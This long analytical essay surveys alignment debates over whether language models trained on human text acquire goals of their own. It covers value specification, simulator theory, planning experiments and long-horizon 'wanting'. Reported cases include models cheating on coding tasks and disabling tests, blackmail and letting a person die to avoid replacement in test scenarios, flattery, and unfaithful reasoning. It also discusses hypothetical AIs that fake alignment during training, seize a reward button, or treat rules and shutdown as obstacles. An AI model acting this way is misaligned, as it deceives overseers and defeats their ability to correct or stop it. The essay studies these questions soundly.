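Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned. Another commenter then restated the disagreement in a way Barnett accepted. Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target that a machine's goals are unlikely to hit by chance. Barnett thinks developers now have a short description of that target, namely whatever GPT says is good.

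Bensinger answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short description, and nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. He asked for a specific way to use GPT-4 that would. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model could be built into the AI and share its knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it does not provide the method Bensinger asked for.

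How much Barnett's short description helps depends on how much control developers have over a machine's goals. Suppose a machine's goal depends on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and that specifying human values takes 1,000 answers while "ask GPT" takes only 20. If training settles every answer at random, the chance of getting human values is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with the long description and 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, with the short one. The second chance is far better but still hopeless. But a developer who could choose 20 of the answers would succeed with the short description and fail with the long one. In a later exchange with Barnett, in October 2024, Yudkowsky said that nobody has a way of getting an AI "to point at anything".

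Bensinger argued that goals might be harder to teach than facts because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so many kinds of training push it towards reasoning well. But caring less about people need not make its forecasts worse.

A commenter objected that developers can also penalise bad behaviour, so training can correct wrong preferences too. Bensinger replied with the example of developers who want an AI to fill the universe with diamonds. The AI might instead want to calculate digits of pi, and realise that it will be left free to do so later if it makes diamonds now. It would then earn the same rewards as an AI that wanted diamonds, so training could not separate the two. He added that an AI with half of the intended values is under no pressure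 to acquire the rest. The commenter still disagreed, saying that feedback becomes more detailed as a model improves. For instance, a model that has learned not to lie can then learn from further corrections when lying is justified.

Yudkowsky is right that a system can judge values well without pursuing them, as an extreme case shows. Suppose a company builds a system with a grader and a planner. The grader always gives an act the mark that a decent person would give it after careful thought. The planner searches for whatever would rid the world of cancer soonest, like the machine in Soares's example. The company connects the grader only to a printer. The planner chooses to kidnap people for experiments, the printer prints a mark of zero, and the plan goes ahead. The system contains a flawless judge of human values that anyone can consult, but it is just as dangerous as the planner would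 be alone.

Now suppose the company makes the planner choose the act with the highest mark. This works if the grader is never wrong, so Barnett is right that a reliable value function would be extremely useful. But a grader that learned from human writing will make mistakes, and a planner may find them. Suppose that out of a million plans the grader misjudges only one, a catastrophe, and gives it the highest mark. Someone who asks about ten random plans has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing the error, but a planner that compares all million will choose the catastrophe every time. Good answers in conversation are therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to let a planner maximise the grader's marks.

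Yudkowsky raised a related problem in the 2024 exchange. A value function has to exist physically somewhere, and if it is a person pressing a button, the AI could get a high score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett replied that evaluating a plan tends to be easier than producing one, and that AI tools without goals of their own could help people supervise.

One network produces both GPT-4's moral judgments and its actions, so the model does not divide neatly into a grader and a planner. Its developers also trained its behaviour directly. Several commenters therefore asked how anyone could know that it only predicts human preferences and does not share them. Nobody in the discussion could settle this by examining the network.

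One rough check is to compare a model's moral judgments with its behaviour when breaking the rules would help it finish a task. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The model would probably have judged such cheating wrong if asked about it. If so, its judgments and actions did not always match, though this is far from showing that it had dangerous goals.

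### What the older texts support

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that machines could not understand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and the essay is about how much a safe wish must contain. But it also discusses genies of different levels of intelligence, and it is natural to read it as a parable about AI. Yudkowsky denied that it was one, which a LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's post called implausible.

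Other texts quoted by Barnett strongly support MIRI on the narrower question of whether a machine could understand what people want. The 2017 version of its technical agenda repeated Soares's 2015 point that a machine can work out what people want without pursuing it. MIRI compared such a machine to people, who learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but kept using contraceptives. In a 2013 essay about a genie that knows but does not care, Bensinger described an AI that becomes smart enough to fully understand human values but keeps the flawed goals its programmers gave it earlier.

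But the same body of writing also treated value specification as a hard problem in its own right:

- On Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment ideas, the entry on value identification called the complexity of value a "central foreseen difficulty".
- Another Arbital entry described a function that would take a physical description of the universe and return its true value. As of 2017, it reported, every formal proposal for something that could learn this function had failed immediately.
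- In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron, as a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. He said the critical work lay both in teaching an AI the right values and in connecting its decisions to them.

Barnett suggested that MIRI had worried so much about specification partly because it expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous. In 2010 somebody remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and he answered, "Well said." The remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other and did not mention alignment. But on that timetable, an AI would grasp human values too late for people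 to make much use of it. The LessWrong reviewer similarly described the old view as holding that a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, but that this was no help because it would also kill everyone.

Barnett's evidence therefore supports a smaller revision than many of MIRI's critics wanted. MIRI had said that people would need a usable description of human values before they built a superintelligence, and that this would be hard to get. Language models now provide a rough one. But MIRI did not base its case on AI failing to understand people.

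In the 2023 thread, Yudkowsky said that AI arriving through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was a "huge update against alignment success" because such networks are so hard to understand. He made a small update towards success for the possibility that language models would end up at the centre of advanced AI, since readable sentences might then play an essential part in its thinking. He saw little hope in a model's ability to predict human talk about morality, because he did not want to put that in charge of a superintelligence anyway. He wanted goals such as corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people, and he thought human writing would not teach these because humans do not have them. Someone replied that human writing discusses obeying other people's corrections at length.

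By September 2025, Yudkowsky was also describing a different kind of failure. He said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* put little emphasis on his old "fragility of value" argument, which he had illustrated with a nearly correct phone number. He thought current methods were too crude to get that close to the right values. He now expected AI to learn some goals that looked roughly right in training but led somewhere very different when a powerful system pursued them in new situations. This changed the mechanism he predicted but not the outcome.

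### The same conclusion about a different machine

Clara Collier, who is herself worried about superintelligence, thought this was the central problem with the book. In *More Was Possible* (Collier 2025), her review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she wrote that the AI Yudkowsky imagined before 2008 was hand-coded and the book is about neural networks, yet he and Soares "come to the exact same conclusions they always have".

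Collier's best example is the book's emphasis on AI being grown, not crafted. Yudkowsky and Soares use this as a reason to expect strange values, because developers cannot simply write morality into a neural network. But Yudkowsky had also expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. According to Collier, he expected them then because he thought an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. She argued that if an AI would end up with strange values however people built it, the way they build it now is not much of a reason to expect them.

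A MIRI researcher disputed this history in a reply on LessWrong, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. According to the researcher, the old argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. The book discusses neural networks because readers are familiar with ChatGPT, and because current systems show how little their developers understand them.

The same conclusion could be right about two kinds of machine. If nobody knows how to give a machine a chosen goal, programmers who write goals and developers who train for them could both fail. But the two cases need separate evidence. The outcome pump illustrates how hard it is to write down human values, which developers who train a network on human text no longer have to do by hand. The case for catastrophe now depends on showing that training fails too. Yudkowsky's remark that deep learning was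 a huge update against success also suggests that he had become more pessimistic, but he was already so pessimistic that the change could barely show.

Collier suggested that the way AI is grown might make it less alien, because today's models learn from human writing. She found their misbehaviour so far easy to understand. Chatbots flatter users, for example, because flattery keeps people using them and makes money. She said that developers had made open hostility very rare since Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. The MIRI researcher doubted that anyone knew Sydney's motives, and pointed to other failures that did not look hostile, such as models that disabled software tests. Collier accepted that the techniques that fixed Sydney might fail on more capable systems, but thought the book should have mentioned them. She concluded that its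 thesis was "selectively permeable to evidence".

**Whether the case needs a fast takeoff.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Collier replied that this makes failure nearly certain only if superintelligence differs so much from earlier AI that experience with earlier systems would help little. In her view, the book therefore needs a fast takeoff, which it mentions in two sentences of the introduction and does not defend. Collier reported that Yudkowsky read an earlier version of her review and said his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagreed.

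The MIRI researcher sided with Yudkowsky. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which cannot improve itself much until after it has taken over the world. The researcher said that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it this way to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion. *Contra Collier* also compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that is on course to destroy the Earth. Earlier spaceflight would teach engineers a great deal, but they would still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

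In the comments, Collier conceded that she had overstated her claim. The book does not require an intelligence explosion, she now said, but its story does require a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Sable's developers let it think for sixteen hours, and by the end it has a new way of thinking and a workable plan for escape. Another commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had considered similar things but could not carry them out. He thought the engineering advances behind Sable's jump in ability were comparable to those separating real generations of AI.

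Gradual progress lets people practice on systems nearly as capable as the first AI that could defeat them. This should make success with that AI more likely, though they would still get only one try at it. How much more likely depends on how well methods that work on one system transfer to the next, and neither side had a measurement of that. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of extinction, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not shown that every current plan must fail. The MIRI researcher agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain". Without a sudden break, the book's argument supports serious alarm much better than near-certainty.

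### What would count against the argument

Two months after Collier's review, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025) went further and argued that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the question, since they co-founded Mechanize and their critics say its work will destroy the world. They accepted that nobody could fairly demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. But they said that a theory of how deep learning produces goals should also make testable predictions about weaker systems, because otherwise no observation could refute it before the catastrophe.

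Barnett and colleagues found the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of "alien drives" in the online supplement to the pair's book. The supplement lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares think fit this theory much better than the idea that making AI nice is easy. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and several models were willing to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario built by Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drew some users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues replied that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and admire Hitler, so the list was better evidence for human drives than for alien ones.

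Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because developers trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues also objected to this argument, comparing it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They argued that many motives could explain the cookies, but murder is implausible without specific evidence.

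The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know a lot about why colleagues share food and much less about what happens inside a neural network. But Yudkowsky and Soares cannot dismiss good behaviour entirely and still count bad behaviour in their favour. Suppose a chatbot behaves badly in one conversation in 1,000 if it is basically nice, and in ten in 1,000 if it has alien drives. A bad conversation then favours alien drives by ten to one, while a good one favours niceness by only 0.999 to 0.990, so it takes about 250 good conversations to cancel one bad one. If good behaviour were equally likely on both theories, bad behaviour would be too, and neither would be evidence for either theory.

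Millions of good conversations with the same model are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are far from independent tests. A system that behaved well because it expected to gain from doing so would pass all of them. This is also why the pessimists do not expect much warning from weak systems. One defender of the book argued that there are good reasons to expect the most dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable AI, or to be easy to correct before then. He compared this to other arguments that derive a future risk from premises people can examine. Another commenter thought it did not matter whether AI was "alien", since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous.

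These replies answer the charge that the argument is meaningless, because critics can still attack its premises. They do less to justify extreme confidence. If a theory predicts that today's AI will mostly behave well whether or not disaster is coming, good behaviour can neither refute nor support the theory.

Some people on the pessimistic side have said what would shift their views. Yudkowsky's small positive update depended on readable sentences being essential to an AI's thinking. Bensinger asked how, concretely, good language ability would help people handle superintelligence. He also said that if MIRI had ever treated poor language ability as a big part of the problem, it should be easy to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so. A commenter who shared much of their outlook said he would update if developers made language models that users could not trick into breaking their rules, without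 relying on separate filters. The MIRI researcher who answered Collier offered to bet that nobody had solved alignment even for present language models, with a survey of alignment researchers to settle it.

Most of these would change only part of the overall assessment, and a bet on current models would not test what happens with much stronger ones. Barnett ran into the same difficulty in 2023, when he offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. A commenter sympathetic to MIRI replied that he expected this too, but disagreed with Barnett about what would happen once AI decisively passed the human level.

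## Scale: whether predicting people who plan produces a planner

A language model's good behaviour can only be misleading if the model has some aim of its own, and it is not obvious where a text predictor would get one. Soon after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky suggested that greater scale might be enough. On his account, as developers improve the predictor, it becomes able to plan because some of the text it predicts comes from people who plan, and it may eventually start planning for itself. Nobody has to build a planner or reward the model for achieving anything in the world.

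### Why prediction has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was answering the many people who had reasoned that a machine trained on human writing could not become cleverer than the humans who wrote it.

His simplest example is a list in which each line gives a number and then the two primes that produce it when multiplied. Suppose one line reads 8,051, 83, 97. The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. The model sees the product first, so to predict 83 it has to factor 8,051. If it cannot factor, the best it can do is notice that the smaller prime must be below 90. There are 24 such primes, and if it treats them as equally likely it gives 83 a probability of 1/24 and incurs a penalty of

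ln 24 ≈ 3.2.

A model that can factor has a penalty close to zero, so pretraining keeps favouring better factoring after the model can do everything the writer did. Yudkowsky said GPT obviously would not be able to factor products of primes of any significant size.

He made the same point with hashes. A hash function scrambles any text into a short string and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the password that produced it. The writer ran the function once per password. A predictor that sees the hash first, and knows only that the password is one of a million common ones, would have to run the function about half a million times on average to find the password.

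Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out. An essay may have taken its author days to write, but the model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers. Yudkowsky quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that predicting text means predicting the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow".

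Planning is one of these processes. If a general's letters order boots in March and bridging equipment in May, a model that has learned only how generals write will predict his June letter fairly well. A model that infers which river he means to cross, and what he still needs to cross it, will predict the letter better, but it has to do some of the general's reasoning to make those inferences.

Yudkowsky used himself as an example when he talked to Patel. He reflects on his own thinking and wants to improve it, he looks at the world and asks how to change it, and he sometimes tries to persuade people. He thought a system that predicted him very accurately would need these abilities somewhere inside it and would have to be somewhat smarter than he is. He admitted that this was "not airtight logic".

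Shortly before GPT-4's release, he had used the connection between ability and prediction to reassure people. According to the *Full Transcript* of his interview with the podcast Bankless, he put the danger from ChatGPT itself at zero, partly because it sometimes failed to predict what a human would say next. If it had the abilities it needed to do better, he argued, it would probably be using them to predict. This inference works only while the network uses all its abilities for prediction, and he expected that to stop being true of much stronger systems.

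Critics mostly objected to a stronger claim in the 2023 post, where Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. One commenter replied that the comparison makes little sense because human brains also predict what their senses will receive next, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitating human text limits a machine to human ability.

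Another commenter saw no reason to think that real networks would ever become that good at prediction. The hash example partly supports this doubt. A nearly correct guess at a password produces a completely different hash, so partial progress towards reversing the function doesn't lower a network's penalty, and gradient descent has nothing to build on. The examples show that pretraining would favour superhuman abilities if a network came close to having them. How many of those abilities larger networks acquire is an empirical question.

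### The actor and the part

Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actor to explain how it could have aims of its own. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes will make them when she plays you on stage, but that does not mean she is prone to them. In his more extreme version, someone makes up nonsense words, and a listening mind gives a 20% chance that the next one will be "mongo". That mind could play the speaker convincingly while being far more capable. He said that GPT models were not at this level.

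Patel thought that training on human text would give a model something like human psychology, because it would have to simulate the thoughts and emotions behind the words. Yudkowsky replied that nobody thinks the person who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer is really Buffy. Patel then compared the model to a child who is told to be nice and usually becomes nice instead of pretending for twenty years. Yudkowsky said a better comparison was a child told to act like an alien. His parents had raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to give the answers they expected without believing them.

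Patel's best argument was that a network pretending to be a character has to represent both the character and the pretender, so gradient descent should tend to favour a simpler network that just is the character. Yudkowsky answered that a pretrained model has to predict everyone on the internet and switch between them as soon as the speaker changes, so there is no single person for it to become. He said that being able to predict every chess player in a database is very different from being an average player. This is a good answer for a pretrained model, but it is weaker for a chatbot, which developers train to keep playing the same part.

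Yudkowsky thought that current systems were not smart enough to contain "a deep conniving actress" who thinks at length about how to predict the next word. In the most speculative step of his argument, he suspected that as the characters became smarter, the part of the system that predicts them would at some point acquire "a new coherence". He did not say how large a model this would take, or what would happen inside the network.

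Yudkowsky only suspected that coherence would appear, but he was much more confident about what would follow if it did. He expected the system's motive to be a distorted version of wanting to predict accurately, and he thought there was no real chance that it would be an average of human motives. He also said that even an exact desire for predictable text would not protect anyone, because the universe with the most predictable text has no humans in it. Patel suggested that the system might keep people alive as a source of text, and Yudkowsky replied that once they were gone there would be nobody left to predict.

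### Characters without an actor

Seven months before Yudkowsky's post, the pseudonymous writer Janus published a different account, describing models like GPT as simulators. Earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out commands. Janus argued that a pretrained model is none of these, though it can write as characters that resemble any of them.

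Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student who fails an exam, but we attribute the failure to the student. Similarly, a character in the model's text may have beliefs, goals and plans that the model itself need not have. The model will continue a villain's scheme, and just as readily write the scene where the scheme fails.

Janus also doubted that GPT is an agent that only wants to play roles or predict text well. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down, as instrumental convergence implies for almost any goal. But nothing encourages this behaviour in pretraining, because the model's guesses have no consequences, and Janus had seen no sign of it.

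Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained the idea to a larger audience in *Janus' simulators* (2023). He wrote that a person whose job is to predict the text of a manuscript in Oxford might phone the librarian and ask what it says. GPT never considers this, although ChatGPT could probably explain how to make the call. Alexander expected that GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models would not consider it either, however good they became at prediction.

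Neither Janus nor Alexander thought this made language models safe, because a model could play a dangerous character very competently. Alexander imagined someone asking for the best way to obtain paperclips. If the model took the question literally, it might have to work out what a machine that cared only about paperclips would do, and answer with a program that turns the model into such a machine. A careless user might then run the program, even though the model had never had the goal of obtaining paperclips.

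The two accounts imply different things about a much larger model trained only to predict text. If Janus and Alexander are right, its characters become more capable, but their aims still disappear when the prompt changes. The model should be equally good at playing a prisoner planning an escape and the warden trying to stop him. If Yudkowsky is right, the same is true up to some size, and then an aim that belongs to no character starts to affect the text. That aim might appear as a tendency that many unrelated characters share.

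Yudkowsky did not say how large a model must be before predicting people makes it a planner, so finding a model that behaves like a simulator cannot refute him. His claim is also becoming hard to test, because developers give their strongest models a lot of training besides predicting human text. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* wrote that by 2024 the question of a model trained only on human text had become academic. The same reviewer complained that Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are predictors and not simulators, but argues only that developers train them on a prediction task.

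### Having an ability and having a use for it

Both sides accept that a very good predictor of people will contain some ability to plan. They disagree about whether it would use that ability for anything except prediction. Janus's account applies to GPT only insofar as training produced a system that does what it was scored on. Yudkowsky does not expect that condition to hold.

Pretraining does act against a model that openly uses its abilities for something else. Suppose a chess position offers one good move and one tempting blunder, and beginners choose the good move 30% of the time. A model that uses its chess skill to predict beginners gives the good move 30%, and its average penalty is

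0.3 × ln(1/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.61.

A model that uses the same skill to win might give the good move 97%, and its average penalty on beginners' games is

0.3 × ln(1/0.97) + 0.7 × ln(1/0.03) ≈ 2.46.

Gradient descent will remove this habit quickly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that text manipulating people into giving up control would be a prediction error, because none of the sources the model learned from would have written it. Somebody replied that this assumes training has given the system the goal its developers intended.

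The gap described in that reply is real, and Bensinger had illustrated it with his diamond-making AI. But his example only shows that a system with a different aim could score just as well. His AI also had to know that training would end and care about what happened afterwards. A network that only predicts text would have to acquire both as a side effect, and keep them even though they don't improve its predictions. Patel's point about simplicity counts against this.

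Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that it happens anyway, as in MIRI's example of contraceptives. He told Patel that many parents would let a doctor replace all of a child's DNA with some other material if the child would be healthier and smarter. Patel objected that most people still want children and have them, and saw this as grounds for hope. Yudkowsky replied that this was only because nobody had offered them anything better.

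Even if Yudkowsky is right about parents, evolution differs from pretraining in what it rewards. Natural selection acted on the results of people's behaviour over a lifetime, so lasting desires that steered behaviour were useful. Pretraining scores a model on one prediction at a time. Evolution is therefore good evidence that goals can drift away from what training rewards when training rewards results, but much weaker evidence that lasting goals will appear when training rewards only predictions.

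The acting comparison has a similar problem. An actress has aims of her own because she has a life outside the theatre, and pretraining gives a network no such life. Yudkowsky would probably answer that the machinery for predicting people could become something with aims. He told Patel that he did not trust the "blind hope" that all of the network's ability would go into pretending. Patel accepted that nobody could guarantee this, but said that being wary was very different from saying there was no hope. Patel had the stronger argument on this point, because Yudkowsky had given reasons to worry about what a large predictor might contain but no mechanism that would make an independent aim likely.

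### Planning inside language models

Researchers have since looked inside language models for signs of planning, mostly by having them write rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning from improvising. To complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an improvising model writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end, while a planning model chooses "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads up to it.

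In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. When it finished a couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", it already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the words before the rhyme. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it does not rhyme.

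Their evidence came from a few examples in a model that outsiders cannot examine, so in *What's the plan?* Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 publicly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, on lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another. They then added the average difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. Given a first line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

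Maar and colleagues also took couplets the models had completed, removed the first line and the final word, and asked each model to fill in the missing word in its own line. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line led up to it. They tested all but one of the models both before and after instruction training. The pretrained versions also showed signs of planning, so planning does not seem to come only from the later training.

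In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models for a stricter kind of planning, in which a model represents a later word and chooses the words before it to fit. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" only if it already represents "accountant" as the coming noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the internal features that represented the coming noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made smaller models much more likely to choose "an" correctly.

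Hanna and Ameisen got weaker results with couplets. They could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words these models wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. Even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several words ahead. The models also used different mechanisms for different tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that larger models acquire a collection of separate planning abilities. Yudkowsky's "new coherence" would presumably have to be much more unified than this, though he expected it only in far stronger systems.

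A network can also contain information about its future output without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to guess a couplet's final word from a model's activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the classifiers did much better there than on the words that followed. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched the final word to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, because those models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line.

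This is partly why Maar and colleagues can call implicit planning universal while Hanna and Ameisen call it rare. Maar and colleagues often got their effect by changing the activations at the rhyming word itself, which can show that a model looks back at that word but not that it has already settled on an ending. The results also complicate the idea that planning simply grows with size, since the 27-billion-parameter model used the information at the line break and the 70-billion-parameter model did not.

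The experiments support the first half of Yudkowsky's argument. Models trained mainly to predict the next word sometimes prepare for later ones, and within a model family this tends to become more common as the models get larger. But the planned word is often only a few tokens away, and the experiments give no evidence of aims that extend beyond the current line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction may teach so little planning because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when a model fails to prepare for "accountant", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They think reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan.

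### How far the assistant character reaches

Almost everyone who uses a language model talks to the assistant character that its developers trained it to play. Alexander thought that ChatGPT was still a simulator after RLHF, but one that always simulated a helpful, harmless and honest assistant and described itself as that character would. If so, an assistant saying it has no hidden goals is poor evidence about whether the network has any.

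Experimental evidence indicates that an assistant's account of itself can be wrong in simpler ways. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and then asked them to reason step by step. The models often wrote plausible explanations for the wrong answer without revealing what had biased them. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found the same problem in newer models that reason at length before answering. The assistant's visible reasoning therefore does not always determine its answer. People also rationalise, though, and a model can invent reasons for an answer somebody nudged it towards without having any aim of its own.

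Alexander compared people to language models, suggesting that babies start out as predictors of the world and that reward and punishment from their parents shape them into a character they eventually take to be themselves. In a later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he called the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels", because at the level where an AI only predicts tokens, a person only predicts sensations. If the comparison holds, a trained character could govern a model's behaviour about as thoroughly as a self governs a person's. It would also mean that the prediction task alone does not show that a model lacks goals, which would weaken the more confident versions of the simulator account.

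Misbehaviour by assistants is hard to interpret because both accounts can explain it. When an assistant cheats on a coding task, the model may have slipped into a different character, or training may have left the intended character incomplete. Someone who accepts the acting comparison could instead say that the cheating reveals the actress's own aims. An aim behind the character should make separate failures serve the same end, but most of the failures that Yudkowsky and Soares list, such as flattering a user and praising Hitler, do not.

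The cases in which models blackmailed someone or let a person die to avoid being replaced fit better, because both acts could serve self-preservation. But these cases came from test scenarios, and stories about machines that resist being shut down are common in the text models learn from, so a simulator could produce the same behaviour by continuing such a story.

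## Long tasks and agent scaffolds: when a system counts as wanting something

When a model resists replacement in a test, an observer cannot easily tell whether it has an aim of its own or is playing a part, because the difference lies inside the network. In November 2023, Soares proposed a way of talking about wanting that does not require looking inside. His LessWrong post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), responded to people asking when those who had expected "agents" would update, given how little language models seemed to want. Soares noted that the models of that year were poor at long projects, such as new large-scale engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and that they showed little that looked like desire. He claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact", which would mean that companies could not make models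 good at long projects without also making them behave more as if they wanted things.

### The blender that goes to the pantry

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and past many obstacles. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays wants checkmate in this sense. He also uses an example borrowed from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself into an outlet, people might start talking about its goals without knowing how it worked inside. Soares treated this kind of wanting as a matter of degree, and the models of 2023 already had a little of it, since they could play chess fairly well.

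In 2021, Yudkowsky described to Ngo a cat that catches mice. The cat wants the mouse in Soares's sense too, but Yudkowsky used the example to infer how the cat must work inside. Soares's definition depends only on whether a system succeeds, so anyone who can watch the system work can apply it.

Soares argues that the world is large and mostly out of sight, so any long project runs into surprises. A system that gives up at each surprise, or gets distracted by something more interesting, will seldom reach its original target. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore keep finding ways past obstacles and returning to its target, and Soares calls that behaviour wanting. He described the point as "almost tautological", and the last step is true by definition. But the claim that systems can only complete long tasks by returning to a target could be false, and a critic would have to find another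 way of completing them.

A simplified case shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that something goes wrong, such as a missing file or a supplier who cancels. A system that never recovers finishes only if nothing goes wrong at all, which has a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

A system that recovers from nine obstacles in ten fails at any given step only 0.5% of the time, so its chance of finishing is

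0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The two systems would look almost the same on single steps, since each step goes smoothly 95% of the time. Over 500 steps, the better system's chance of success falls to about 8%, and it would have to recover from 99 obstacles in 100 to raise that to 78%.

Recovering from an obstacle takes both skill and constancy. Suppose a system gets past every obstacle but drifts to a different target half the time. It goes wrong on 2.5% of steps and finishes the 50-step task only about 28% of the time. This is the kind of failure Soares had in mind when he wrote about wandering off. But a system can also keep trying steadily and fail because it does not know how to fix the problem. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out beneath the post that most people could not write a coherent series of novels either. He was arguing about whether GPT-4 deserved to be called AGI, but his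 remark also counts against Soares's equating of long-task ability with wanting, because people who cannot write novels still want plenty of things. Success at long tasks may be good evidence of wanting in Soares's sense, but failure is poor evidence against it, so "the same fact" is too strong.

Soares also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. He relied on MIRI's old example of people who use birth control. He thought an AI's real target would very probably be "a tangled web of correlates" of the intended one. By the time its developers noticed, they would have built something that is very good at getting around obstacles, and their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

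The same arithmetic shows how a system could come to treat rules as obstacles. Suppose one obstacle in five is a restriction, meaning that the system needs something it isn't allowed to use. A system that gets past 90% of obstacles, including restrictions, still finishes the 50-step task 78% of the time. A system that is equally skilled technically but always stops at a restriction fails on 1.4% of steps and finishes about 49% of the time. Selecting by completion rate alone would favor the system that breaks rules, which is part of why pessimists worry about training that rewards outcomes. However, a system can also ask for permission, and developers can count a broken rule as a failure.

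### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied beneath the post that Soares was overstating the link and "should be updating some now". He agreed that more powerful systems were more likely to want things. But he thought Soares's intuitions were doing badly, because AI was already getting better at longer and longer tasks without seeming to want much. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected Soares would still be writing posts like this one after AI had made research ten times faster.

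He instead expected that a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to end up wanting reward, or wanting something that reliably goes along with reward. He considered this much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim. His prediction depends more on general competence than on the length of tasks, so every newly trained model provides some evidence about it.

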